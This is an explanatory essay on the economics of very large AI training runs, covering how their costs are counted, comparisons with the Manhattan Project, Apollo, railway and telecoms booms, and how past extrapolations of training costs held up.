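# The economic feasibility of very large AI training investments

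## What a training project costs and how the cost is counted

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by processing enormous amounts of text and other data in a computation called a training run. In 2020 the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, and training projects as large relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo Moon programme were hypothetical. By late 2026 large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI. It has therefore become a practical question whether private investors or governments could pay for training projects on the Manhattan or Apollo scale, and how much language work, such as customer service, translation and programming, the resulting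 models would have to take over to repay the investment.

Published figures for the cost of AI range from tens of millions of dollars to a trillion, mostly because people count different things as the cost.

Training also differs from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A developer pays for a training run once, before the model has earned anything, but pays for inference with every query, so that cost grows with sales. The same chips can do either job. The technical distinction has also blurred a little, because many developers now train partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. Making those attempts is itself inference, and it uses chips less efficiently than the rest of training. Denain and Wu (2026) allow for this when they convert computation into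 dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

### What the money buys

Most of the money spent on a very large AI training project buys machines. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, has modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of power for its computers, roughly the demand of a million homes. The owner pays for servers with Nvidia chips, the network that joins them, a building with liquid cooling, electrical substations, external fibre cables and land. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the totals as $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the full cost of ownership. On the model's assumptions about load and electricity prices, power costs roughly $590 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

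The annual cost depends more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. The model's central figure for the whole site is about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that this would rise to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Staff are the other large cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) added up spending on hardware, energy and research staff over the entire development of several models, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total when their company equity was included, and 19–33% when it was not. Computing hardware accounted for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Within hardware, server components other than the chips made up 15–22% of the total, and the links between machines made up 9–13%. These percentages describe models developed before the gigawatt sites,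 so they are at best a rough guide to the present.

That accounting does not list data as a separate cost. Developers collect text and code from the web, license some of it, and generate some with existing models. The accounting includes the cost of generating data under computing.

### Four costs that people confuse

The cost of a final training run covers only the computation that produced the released model. There are two usual ways to estimate it, and Epoch AI applied both to Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. It estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour of work by an Nvidia H100, the chip the industry now uses as a standard unit for measuring computation. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run cost about $490 million. The other method spreads the chips' cost over their useful life, charges the run for its share, and adds the cost of electricity.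 It also gave $490 million. Both methods start from the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't check that number, which rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

A developer's yearly research compute is much larger than the compute used for its final training runs. It also includes small-scale experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that are never released. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which final runs took about a tenth. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly run, because a mistake in the method would waste the whole run.

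Another figure is the purchase price of the cluster, which covers the chips, the network and usually the site around them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. It gives a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole facility, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity. A cluster lasts for years and serves many training runs, along with a lot of inference. The developer may also rent computing instead of buying a cluster. MiniMax, for instance, rents all its research computing from cloud companies, so the purchase price appears in another company's accounts.

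The whole industry's capital expenditure is larger still, at close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI, which made that estimate, adds that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers. Using the $1 trillion figure as the cost of training a model would overstate that cost by a factor of about two thousand.

### From dollars to computation

Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. To get from a budget to a quantity of FLOP takes four numbers:

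*total FLOP = price of the cluster × FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × seconds of running*

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that an H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar spent. It assumes a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40% of the chips' rated speed.

Suppose a developer has a $10 billion cluster. At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, its rated speed is 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation it performs 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, uses about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1.5 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

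The price-performance figure dates from mid-2025, and chips have improved since. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, and that at the end of 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times as much per dollar as the H100. These numbers cover only the chip's price, not the server or network, so they cannot simply replace 2.2 × 10¹⁰ in the formula. They give an optimistic bound if we assume that everything around the chip got cheaper at the same rate. New Carlisle's $35 billion, which includes the building, works out to only about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, slightly below the figure in the formula.

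| Assumption | FLOP from a $10 billion cluster in 100 days |
|---|---|
| The example as given | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |
| A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, as Berg and Ho allow | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| New Carlisle's capital cost per unit of computing | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit, which doubles the speed | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| The whole cluster improves as much as the GB300 chip | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

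The effects in the last two rows can combine to give about 3.5 × 10²⁷. But 40% utilisation is a little high; an earlier Epoch AI report assumed 35%. The conversion is therefore accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough to distinguish a one-billion-dollar project from a hundred-billion-dollar one.

The example run cost much less than the $10 billion cluster, because the developer still has the cluster afterwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) counts only the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up. If the chips last four years and lose value evenly, a 100-day run uses just under 7% of their life, or about $680 million of hardware. The same run costs $1.4 billion with the two-year life that the report assumed, and about $390 million with a seven-year life.

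Assuming that chips lose value evenly probably understates the loss in the early months. If the resale value of old chips falls in step with the 49% yearly improvement in new ones, a $10 billion cluster loses about $1 billion in its first 100 days. Rental prices give a similar figure. The example cluster has about 220,000 H100s, so 100 days is about 530 million chip-hours, which would cost just under $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. But rent also has to cover electricity, the building and the owner's profit. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* treats cloud prices as an overestimate for a similar reason, since developers mostly own their chips or have private deals. A reasonable estimate for the cost of this run seems to be between $700 million and $1.1 billion.

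### What a final run costs now

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the cost of current final training runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion. The estimate for Grok 4 is consistent with the $500 million figure. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

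Some well-known models cost less to train. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at "a few tens of millions of dollars", based on comments from Anthropic. Estimates for the big runs are imprecise. For one OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a duration of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but developers seldom publish anything that would narrow the range.

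A training run costing more than $1 billion may well have already happened without its cost being made public. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate the most expensive run would have cost more than $1.5 billion by mid-2026. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, which is more than enough for such a run. Using the whole site for 100 days would provide 3.6 billion H100-hours, which would cost about $7 billion at $2 an hour. The real cost would be lower because newer chips do the same work for less money.

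### Raising the money and earning it back

A very large training project is feasible if a developer or government can raise the money and the returns would justify spending it. These two conditions depend on different measures of cost. In the worked example, the developer or government has to raise the full $10 billion before the run starts. The finished model, however, has to earn back only the $700 million to $1.1 billion that its run used up, plus its share of the cost of experiments and staff. The rest of the $10 billion has to come from the cluster's other uses over its remaining life.

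Investors can fund data centres before it is clear whether revenue will repay the investment, and the data centres can be built even if it never does. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, and lenders arranged much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. In June 2026 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the cost of training was pushing companies like hers to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). By November the company expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that the company warned it needs "significant"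 revenue growth to meet its obligations.

More spending does not guarantee a better product. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improved methods its rivals had found. If they are right, xAI spent too little on research relative to the training run.

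Conversely, a project that would repay its cost may still find no funder. It may be too big for any one lender, or take too long. A half-trained model is also worse collateral than chips, because a bank could do very little with it. And if most of the expense lies in finding out what works, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Customers and rivals might then gain far more than the project cost while its investors lost money. A government could still have reason to pay for such a project, since it can count national security or a larger tax base as a return and does not have to recover the cost from sales.

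## Comparison with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the railways

The simplest argument that someone could pay for a very large training project is that societies have paid for comparable things before. The United States twice put about 0.4% of a year's output into a single technical goal, first the atomic bomb and then the Moon landing. Private investors put several times that share into railways. An economy could presumably afford such a share again. American GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so 0.4% would be about $130 billion a year, enough for three or four sites the size of New Carlisle. This argument is only about whether anyone could raise the money.

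The amounts in the table are not adjusted for inflation. The yearly figures for the Manhattan Project, the railways and telecoms are rough conversions from shares of GDP.

| Project | Total cost | Cost in the peak year | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | about $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.4% |
| British railways, 1840s | 15–20% of one year's GDP | £30–40 million | 7% |
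| American railways, 1870s | no agreed total | about $0.2 billion | 2–3% |
| American telecoms, late 1990s | over $100 billion on fibre alone, 1998–2000 | about $120 billion | 1.2% |
| AI in the United States, 2026 | about $1.1 trillion in 2025–26 (five companies, all capital expenditure) | about $640 billion | 2% |

### Why the published figures differ

The shares for the two state projects come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), which puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion, but stops at the end of 1945. Spending peaked in 1946 according to the Congressional Research Service and in 1944 according to Brookings. This difference hardly affects the share, because American GDP stayed between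 $224 billion and $228 billion over those years, according to Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*.

Some comparisons put the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP, but that figure appears to be several years of spending divided by one year of GDP. The investor Tunguz, for example, gives 0.9% as the project's share in a peak year of 1945, yet the $36 billion (in 2025 dollars) listed beside it is the cost of the whole project.

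The usual figures for Apollo are 0.4% of GDP, which covers Apollo alone, and 0.8%, which covers all of NASA. Apollo received $3.0 billion in 1966, or 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho use the 0.8% figure, which is $244 billion a year at 2025 GDP. The lunar effort took about three-fifths of NASA's money between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, and that fraction of 0.8% would be just under 0.5% of GDP. The Planetary Society's total of $25.8 billion is higher than the Congressional Research Service's $19.4 billion mainly because it includes $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead.

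Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), an early attempt to work out how large training runs could become, scaled the Manhattan Project and Apollo to 2020 GDP. This gave about $60 billion a year for the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.3% of GDP, and about $140 billion for Apollo, roughly 0.7%. The Manhattan figure lies between the project's average share over five years, about 0.2%, and its peak. The Apollo figure is closer to NASA's total share than to Apollo's alone. Dewey also says both programmes cost about 1% of GDP a year, which is too high even on Dewey's own numbers.

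News stories usually adjust for inflation instead of scaling by GDP, which makes the old projects look small because the economy has grown much faster than prices. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost a little under 1% of one year's GDP in total, which today would be around $300 billion, or eight times the inflation-adjusted figure. For Apollo, Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960–1973* gives $298 billion when adjusted for inflation and $655 billion when scaled to 2020 GDP. The GDP-scaled figures are the right ones for the argument from precedent, because that argument is about how much of its output a country was willing to give up.

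The railway figures are less certain. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes the analyst Paul Kedrosky's figure of 6% of GDP for American railways in the late 1800s, and Tunguz gives the same figure. But Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a history of the 1870s boom, puts it at 2–3% in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). A rough calculation supports the lower figure, at least for a typical year. American railway stocks and bonds grew from $1.8 billion in 1860 to $10.6 billion in 1897, according to From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*. That is an average of about $240 million a year, or about 2.4% of the roughly $10 billion the economy produced each year around 1880. The share could have been much higher in single years.

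In *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, Roeloffs (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that AI will overtake the railways as the biggest infrastructure project in American history. AI investment of 2% of GDP in 2026 would be close to the railways' peak if that peak was 2–3% of GDP, but far below it if it was 6%.

FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts peak railway investment in Britain at 7% of GDP, half of all investment in the country. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the British railway booms, gives 15–20% of GDP for the 1840s, but that is the total for the whole boom and isn't comparable with one year of AI spending.

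American telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, as the economist Torsten Slok (2026) shows in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable alone between 1998 and 2000. Telecoms were only part of the 1990s technology boom. Advisor Perspectives notes that other companies were also buying computers and software, and that technology investment as a whole rose much more than AI had raised it by October 2025.

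The figure for AI also depends on which spending is counted. TS Lombard's 2% covers AI and data-centre spending in the United States, which it expects to make up more than 80% of a worldwide $800 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) counts all capital expenditure by the five largest American technology companies, which was $380 billion in 2025 and is forecast to roughly double in 2026, to about 2.4% of GDP. The 2.4% includes spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Some of the computing would also exist without the boom, which has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

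By any of these measures, AI as a whole already takes a much larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. The five companies now spend an average of about $150 billion a year each, or nearly 0.5% of GDP, which is about the share that either project took at its peak. But each company spreads this spending over many data centres, most of which also serve customers. A $500 million final training run costs less than 0.002% of GDP.

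### From precedents to a spending cap

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate the most that a company or state would spend on computation for one AI training run. The figure was an input to her report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated when someone could afford the computation to train an AI that would transform the economy. In the reasoning quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years and Apollo at about 3.6% over its four peak years. From these she assumed that spending on computation for one run could reach about 1% of the GDP of the largest country, which is $320 billion at American GDP in 2026.

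Cotra's figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo both look too high. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 1% of a year's GDP in the mid-1940s. Dreier estimates that all fourteen years of Apollo cost $655 billion, about 3.1% of 2020 GDP, so four years cannot have cost 3.6% unless Cotra's figure includes other NASA spending.

The cap is also generous because it lets a single run cost as much as a whole programme. Elsewhere in the report, Cotra guesses that a large project would cost 2–10 times as much as the computation for its final run. A run at the cap would therefore imply a project costing 2–10% of GDP, though the developer could spread this over several years. In the earlier example, a 100-day run on a $10 billion cluster cost $0.7–1.1 billion. At the same ratio, a $320 billion run would need a cluster costing roughly $3–4.6 trillion. The Manhattan Project and Apollo don't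 support a figure as high as the cap for a single run. But the cap isn't absurd as an outer limit, because economies have put more than 1% of GDP into private investment (American housing reached 6.6% in 2005, according to Slok).

Some readers questioned the use of national GDP. One argued that multinational companies would probably do the spending, and that because they depend on the world economy, the limit might be about four times higher. Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of world output, but would then have used a smaller percentage, because she expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within an entity the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more reference points.

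Cotra also conceded that the limit could be derived from the profit a company could expect. One would estimate how much value a transformative model would create worldwide, how much of that its developer could capture and how large the developer would be, and then calculate what a rational company should invest. She guessed that companies were more likely to spend less than this amount than more, because they might not be able to raise enough capital. For private investment, this method seems better than the megaproject comparison because it would give a low limit for a model that few people would pay for, whereas a share of GDP gives the same limit for any model.

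The report includes part of such a calculation, an estimate of how much a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Cotra thought a large technology company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for such a project. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project, including about $100 billion on computation for the final training run.

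Dewey gave a range of $1 billion to $100 billion per run, with a similar upper figure. The lower end is based on sciences that already rely on expensive experiments. For example, a Mars lander costs $1–3 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider costs about $1 billion a year to run. The upper end assumes that AI becomes critical to international competition, and that a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo divides its yearly budget among a few large runs, which is more realistic than spending it all on one. Dewey's range was for the next 20 to 50 years, but the most expensive runs have reached or nearly reached the lower end in about five.

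### How well the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project was mostly a construction project. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that 73% of the money went on plant and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. A large AI project also spends most of its budget on machines and the buildings that house them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to sell anything. Its report compares them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which had to produce technology that private companies would buy. That programme peaked at 0.1% of GDP, and most of its funding fell steadily once oil became cheaper in the 1980s. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up by the government to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986,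 partly for the same reason. AI developers also depend on private customers, so the energy programme is at least as relevant a precedent as Apollo. People who argue from precedent seldom mention it, perhaps because it was less successful.

A secret wartime project could also overrun its budget in a way few private borrowers could. When President Roosevelt approved the expanded bomb project, his science adviser Vannevar Bush guessed it would cost $400 million. It cost five times as much, and secrecy hid the overrun from nearly all of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. The 0.4% of GDP is therefore what the United States ended up spending, which may be more than it would have agreed to at the start.

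Government funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose quickly and then fell quickly, and The Planetary Society describes Apollo's level of spending as unsustainable. By contrast, Slok reports that analysts expect large cloud companies to spend about 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. The government projects offer no precedent for spending that much for that long.

The railways are a better precedent for private spending on this scale, but they lasted for decades, while AI chips last for years (how many is disputed). Replacing assets worth 10% of GDP as they wear out takes 0.25% of GDP a year if they last 40 years, and 2% if they last five. A railway boom could end and leave a working network that was fairly cheap to maintain. AI companies have to keep spending heavily to maintain their capacity, although each new generation of chips provides more computation for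 the same money. The contrast with telecoms is similar, and *The Capex Cycle* (2026) points out that short-lived hardware makes up a larger part of the cost of AI than it did of fibre.

### What investors earned and what society kept

A boom's size relative to GDP does not help much in predicting its returns. Britain had railway booms in both the 1830s and the 1840s. In *This Time Is Different* (2010), Odlyzko compares the investment of the 1830s, as a share of GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010. That boom was wildly speculative, yet its original investors earned more than the market return. The boom of the 1840s involved about twice as much real investment, by Odlyzko's estimate, and its investors lost about a third of their money. Investors also lost heavily in the American telecoms boom, which was far smaller than either railway boom relative to GDP.

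Odlyzko argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that investors in the 1840s could have known they were making a mistake, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand for the planned railways. People invested anyway, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. In 1846 alone Parliament passed 263 acts for new railway companies, with 9,500 miles of proposed routes, and about a third of the proposed lines were never built, according to *From Poverty to Progress*.

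Britain still gained a vast expansion of its railways, probably at an inflated price. The losses made investors wary of ordinary railway shares for years, but they went on buying railway bonds and preference shares, which pay out before ordinary shares do. So an industry can still raise money after a boom ends badly, but on terms that put less of the risk on new investors.

In the telecoms boom, companies laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time. In 2002, after the sector had crashed, only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use, and roughly $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre had been wasted from the investors' point of view. *The Capex Cycle* notes that the builders' expectations about demand eventually proved right. By then many investors had already lost their money, but the public could use the network.

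A crash in AI would probably leave less of value than the fibre boom did, because fibre could sit unused until demand grew and still be useful, while idle chips soon become outdated. If computation per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, new chips will offer about seven times as much after five years, so a chip left idle for that long would be worth little. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value. The trained models and the knowledge of how to make them would also remain, though running the models would require working chips.

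## Extrapolations of training costs and how they turned out

If economies have a limit on what they would spend on one training run, extrapolation can suggest when spending might reach it. Several researchers have tried this since 2018. They fit a growth rate to the costs of past training runs, extend it, and find the year in which the projected cost reaches a limit such as 1% of GDP. Enough time has passed to check many of these projections against what happened.

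### How the method works

If costs grow at a steady rate, the time left before they reach the limit is:

*years to the limit = log₁₀(limit ÷ starting cost) ÷ growth rate*

The growth rate here is in orders of magnitude a year, so a rate of 0.5 means that costs grow tenfold every two years.

Epoch AI's 2023 report on training costs extrapolated from Minerva, a Google model published in mid-2022, whose final training run cost an estimated $3.27 million. The report set the limit for a run at $233 billion, or 1% of American GDP in 2021. That is about 71,000 times the cost of Minerva, or 4.85 orders of magnitude more. At the report's growth rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1-fold, costs would reach the limit after 9.9 years, in 2032.

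The crossing year depends little on the starting cost or the limit. If Minerva had cost ten times as much, the crossing would come only two years earlier. Raising the limit to $320 billion, which is 1% of GDP in 2026, would delay it by about three months. The growth rate matters much more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate, 0.37 to 0.56, gives crossing years between 2031 and 2036, and a rate of 0.2 would put the crossing in 2046.

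### The trend that had to end

People first extrapolated a trend in computation, not dollars. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from that year, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy. The world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years.

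Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, converted this trend into dollars. Computation was growing about tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so by Carey's calculation the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, including experiments. At that pace a run would cost $200 billion, then 1% of American GDP, in five to six years. Private companies would have to stop sooner. Carey set their limit at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, and the line reached it in 3.5 to 4.5 years. (The notes contain a small slip, which treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings the $200 billion crossing forward by four to six months.)

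Carey argued that the trend would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years, and did not expect anyone to spend $200 billion on a training run in 2023. The upper figure of 10 years allows for specialised chips that make computing a thousand times cheaper. Greg Brockman had told a Congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

The trend ended almost at once. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released in 2020, used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of computation, compared with 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. (One petaFLOPS-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Computation had only doubled in about two and a half years, while a doubling time of three and a half months implied a several-hundredfold increase.

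In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) fitted a trend line to the training computation of all the record-setting models. They thought the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation that the line gave for its release date. They then priced the projected computation at Google's advertised cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. If the trend continued, the most expensive training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021, more than a year of the Apollo programme had cost by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

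Cheaper computing hardly changed this. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass American GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2% of GDP a year, more than five times the programme's real peak share, but at this rate of growth the error moves the date by only about eight months. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. They expected this partly because of the cost, but they also doubted that factories could make enough chips, or that engineers could keep so many chips working together efficiently.

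Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but the slowdown was milder than they seem to have expected. They thought progress would come to depend more on better algorithms and less on larger runs. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept making the runs larger. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with about elevenfold on the old trend. Grok 4, in mid-2025, used about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3. It cost roughly $490 million, close to what Lohn and Musser's extrapolation gave for the end of 2021. Their argument that spending could not keep growing elevenfold a year was compatible with slower but still very fast growth.

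### Trends fitted to dollars

Later researchers estimated the training cost of each model and fitted a trend to those costs. Epoch AI did this in 2023 for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and put the growth in costs at 0.49 orders of magnitude per year. This rate combines an estimate of 0.51, based on the general trend in chip prices, with one of 0.44, based on the prices of the Nvidia chips that developers used.

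When the report looked only at 25 especially large systems since 2015, the growth rate fell to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold. This was partly because a few early outliers, such as AlphaGo Zero, make the later systems look less extreme. But the report also judged that costs at the frontier really were growing more slowly, so it gave a second projection at this rate, based partly on intuition. The projected cost started at $380 million in 2025, with an interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion, and reached $233 billion in 2040, with an interval for that date from 2033 to 2062.

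The plain trend gives about $96 million for mid-2025, a fifth of what Grok 4 cost. Most of the error came from the starting point. When the report came out in January 2023, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 but had not yet announced it. Researchers later estimated that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, twelve times as much as Minerva's. The projected growth rate was close to the actual rate, with the record cost growing by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

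The second projection's $380 million for 2025 was about right. Its slower growth rate applies only from 2025 onwards, so it is too early to judge that rate. The highest publicly known training cost does not seem to have risen since Grok 4, which is some evidence for slower growth, though a costlier run may have gone unreported.

The $40 million figure for GPT-4 comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which used data on 41 models that were each among the ten largest at release. Training costs for these models grew 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders can only estimate, raised the rate to about 3-fold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive public run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. If the same trend continued, the cost would reach $320 billion in mid-2033.

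This projection has been fairly accurate. It implies a cost of about $310 million for mid-2025, when Grok 4 cost more, and about $740 million for July 2026, when the highest publicly known cost was lower.

The projected date also depends on which cost is counted. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run, and purchase costs grew 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the cost of runs. If the 1% limit applies to buying the cluster rather than to the run, costs reach it in late 2029 instead of 2033. The earlier date is the relevant one for a developer trying to raise the money.

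In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) extended growth of 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year much further, to $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, a figure Martens considered implausible. A cost of $40 million for GPT-4, growing 2.4-fold a year, would reach only about $24 billion in mid-2030. Martens appears to have started from a higher cost, since the paper gives $120 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with $30 million in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*.

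Epoch AI had published a still higher figure earlier that year, $140 billion in 2030, on the basis that costs were roughly tripling each year. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) quotes Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, calling this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Epoch AI's cautious projection from 2023 implies $3.8 billion for 2030. The published projections for 2030 therefore range from about $4 billion to $140 billion, mostly because the difference between 1.6-fold and threefold annual growth compounds over several years.

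Starting from $500 million in mid-2026, training costs would reach $320 billion in late 2031 at the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI now estimates, or in late 2033 at 2.4-fold. Like Carey's dates, these are useful for judging roughly when growth must have slowed, but not whether anyone would want to pay for a $320 billion run.

### Forecasts by judgement

Other forecasters relied more on judgement about what developers would do. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and gave $300 million as a conservative estimate. In 2022, Cotra became less confident of the $1 billion figure. Grok 4's training cost fell between these two figures. According to Hadshar, Cotra also expected the most expensive run to produce a model that its developer never released, and to cost perhaps two to eight times as much as the runs for released models.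 If such a run took place in 2025, the $1 billion estimate could have been right.

Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, based on what companies would be willing to pay for a transformative model, and then grow more slowly as it approached 1% of GDP. This gives about $6 billion in 2030. The record training cost has grown faster than that so far, doubling about every eight months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or every eleven months if it did not rise again before July 2026. Cotra's estimates may therefore prove too high for 2025 and too low for 2030.

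The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About thirty superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for later years implied that this cost would double every 8.4 years. Many had taken what they believed current costs to be and applied a modest multiplier. GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, probably already cost more than their forecast for 2024. At the growth rate they forecast, the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050, but Grok 4 passed that figure in 2025.

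People inside the industry, by contrast, tended to overestimate costs. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. No known final training run has come close to $10 billion. The forecast looks better if it covered all of a company's research compute, which cost about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 and, Epoch AI estimates, $4.1 billion at Anthropic in 2025.

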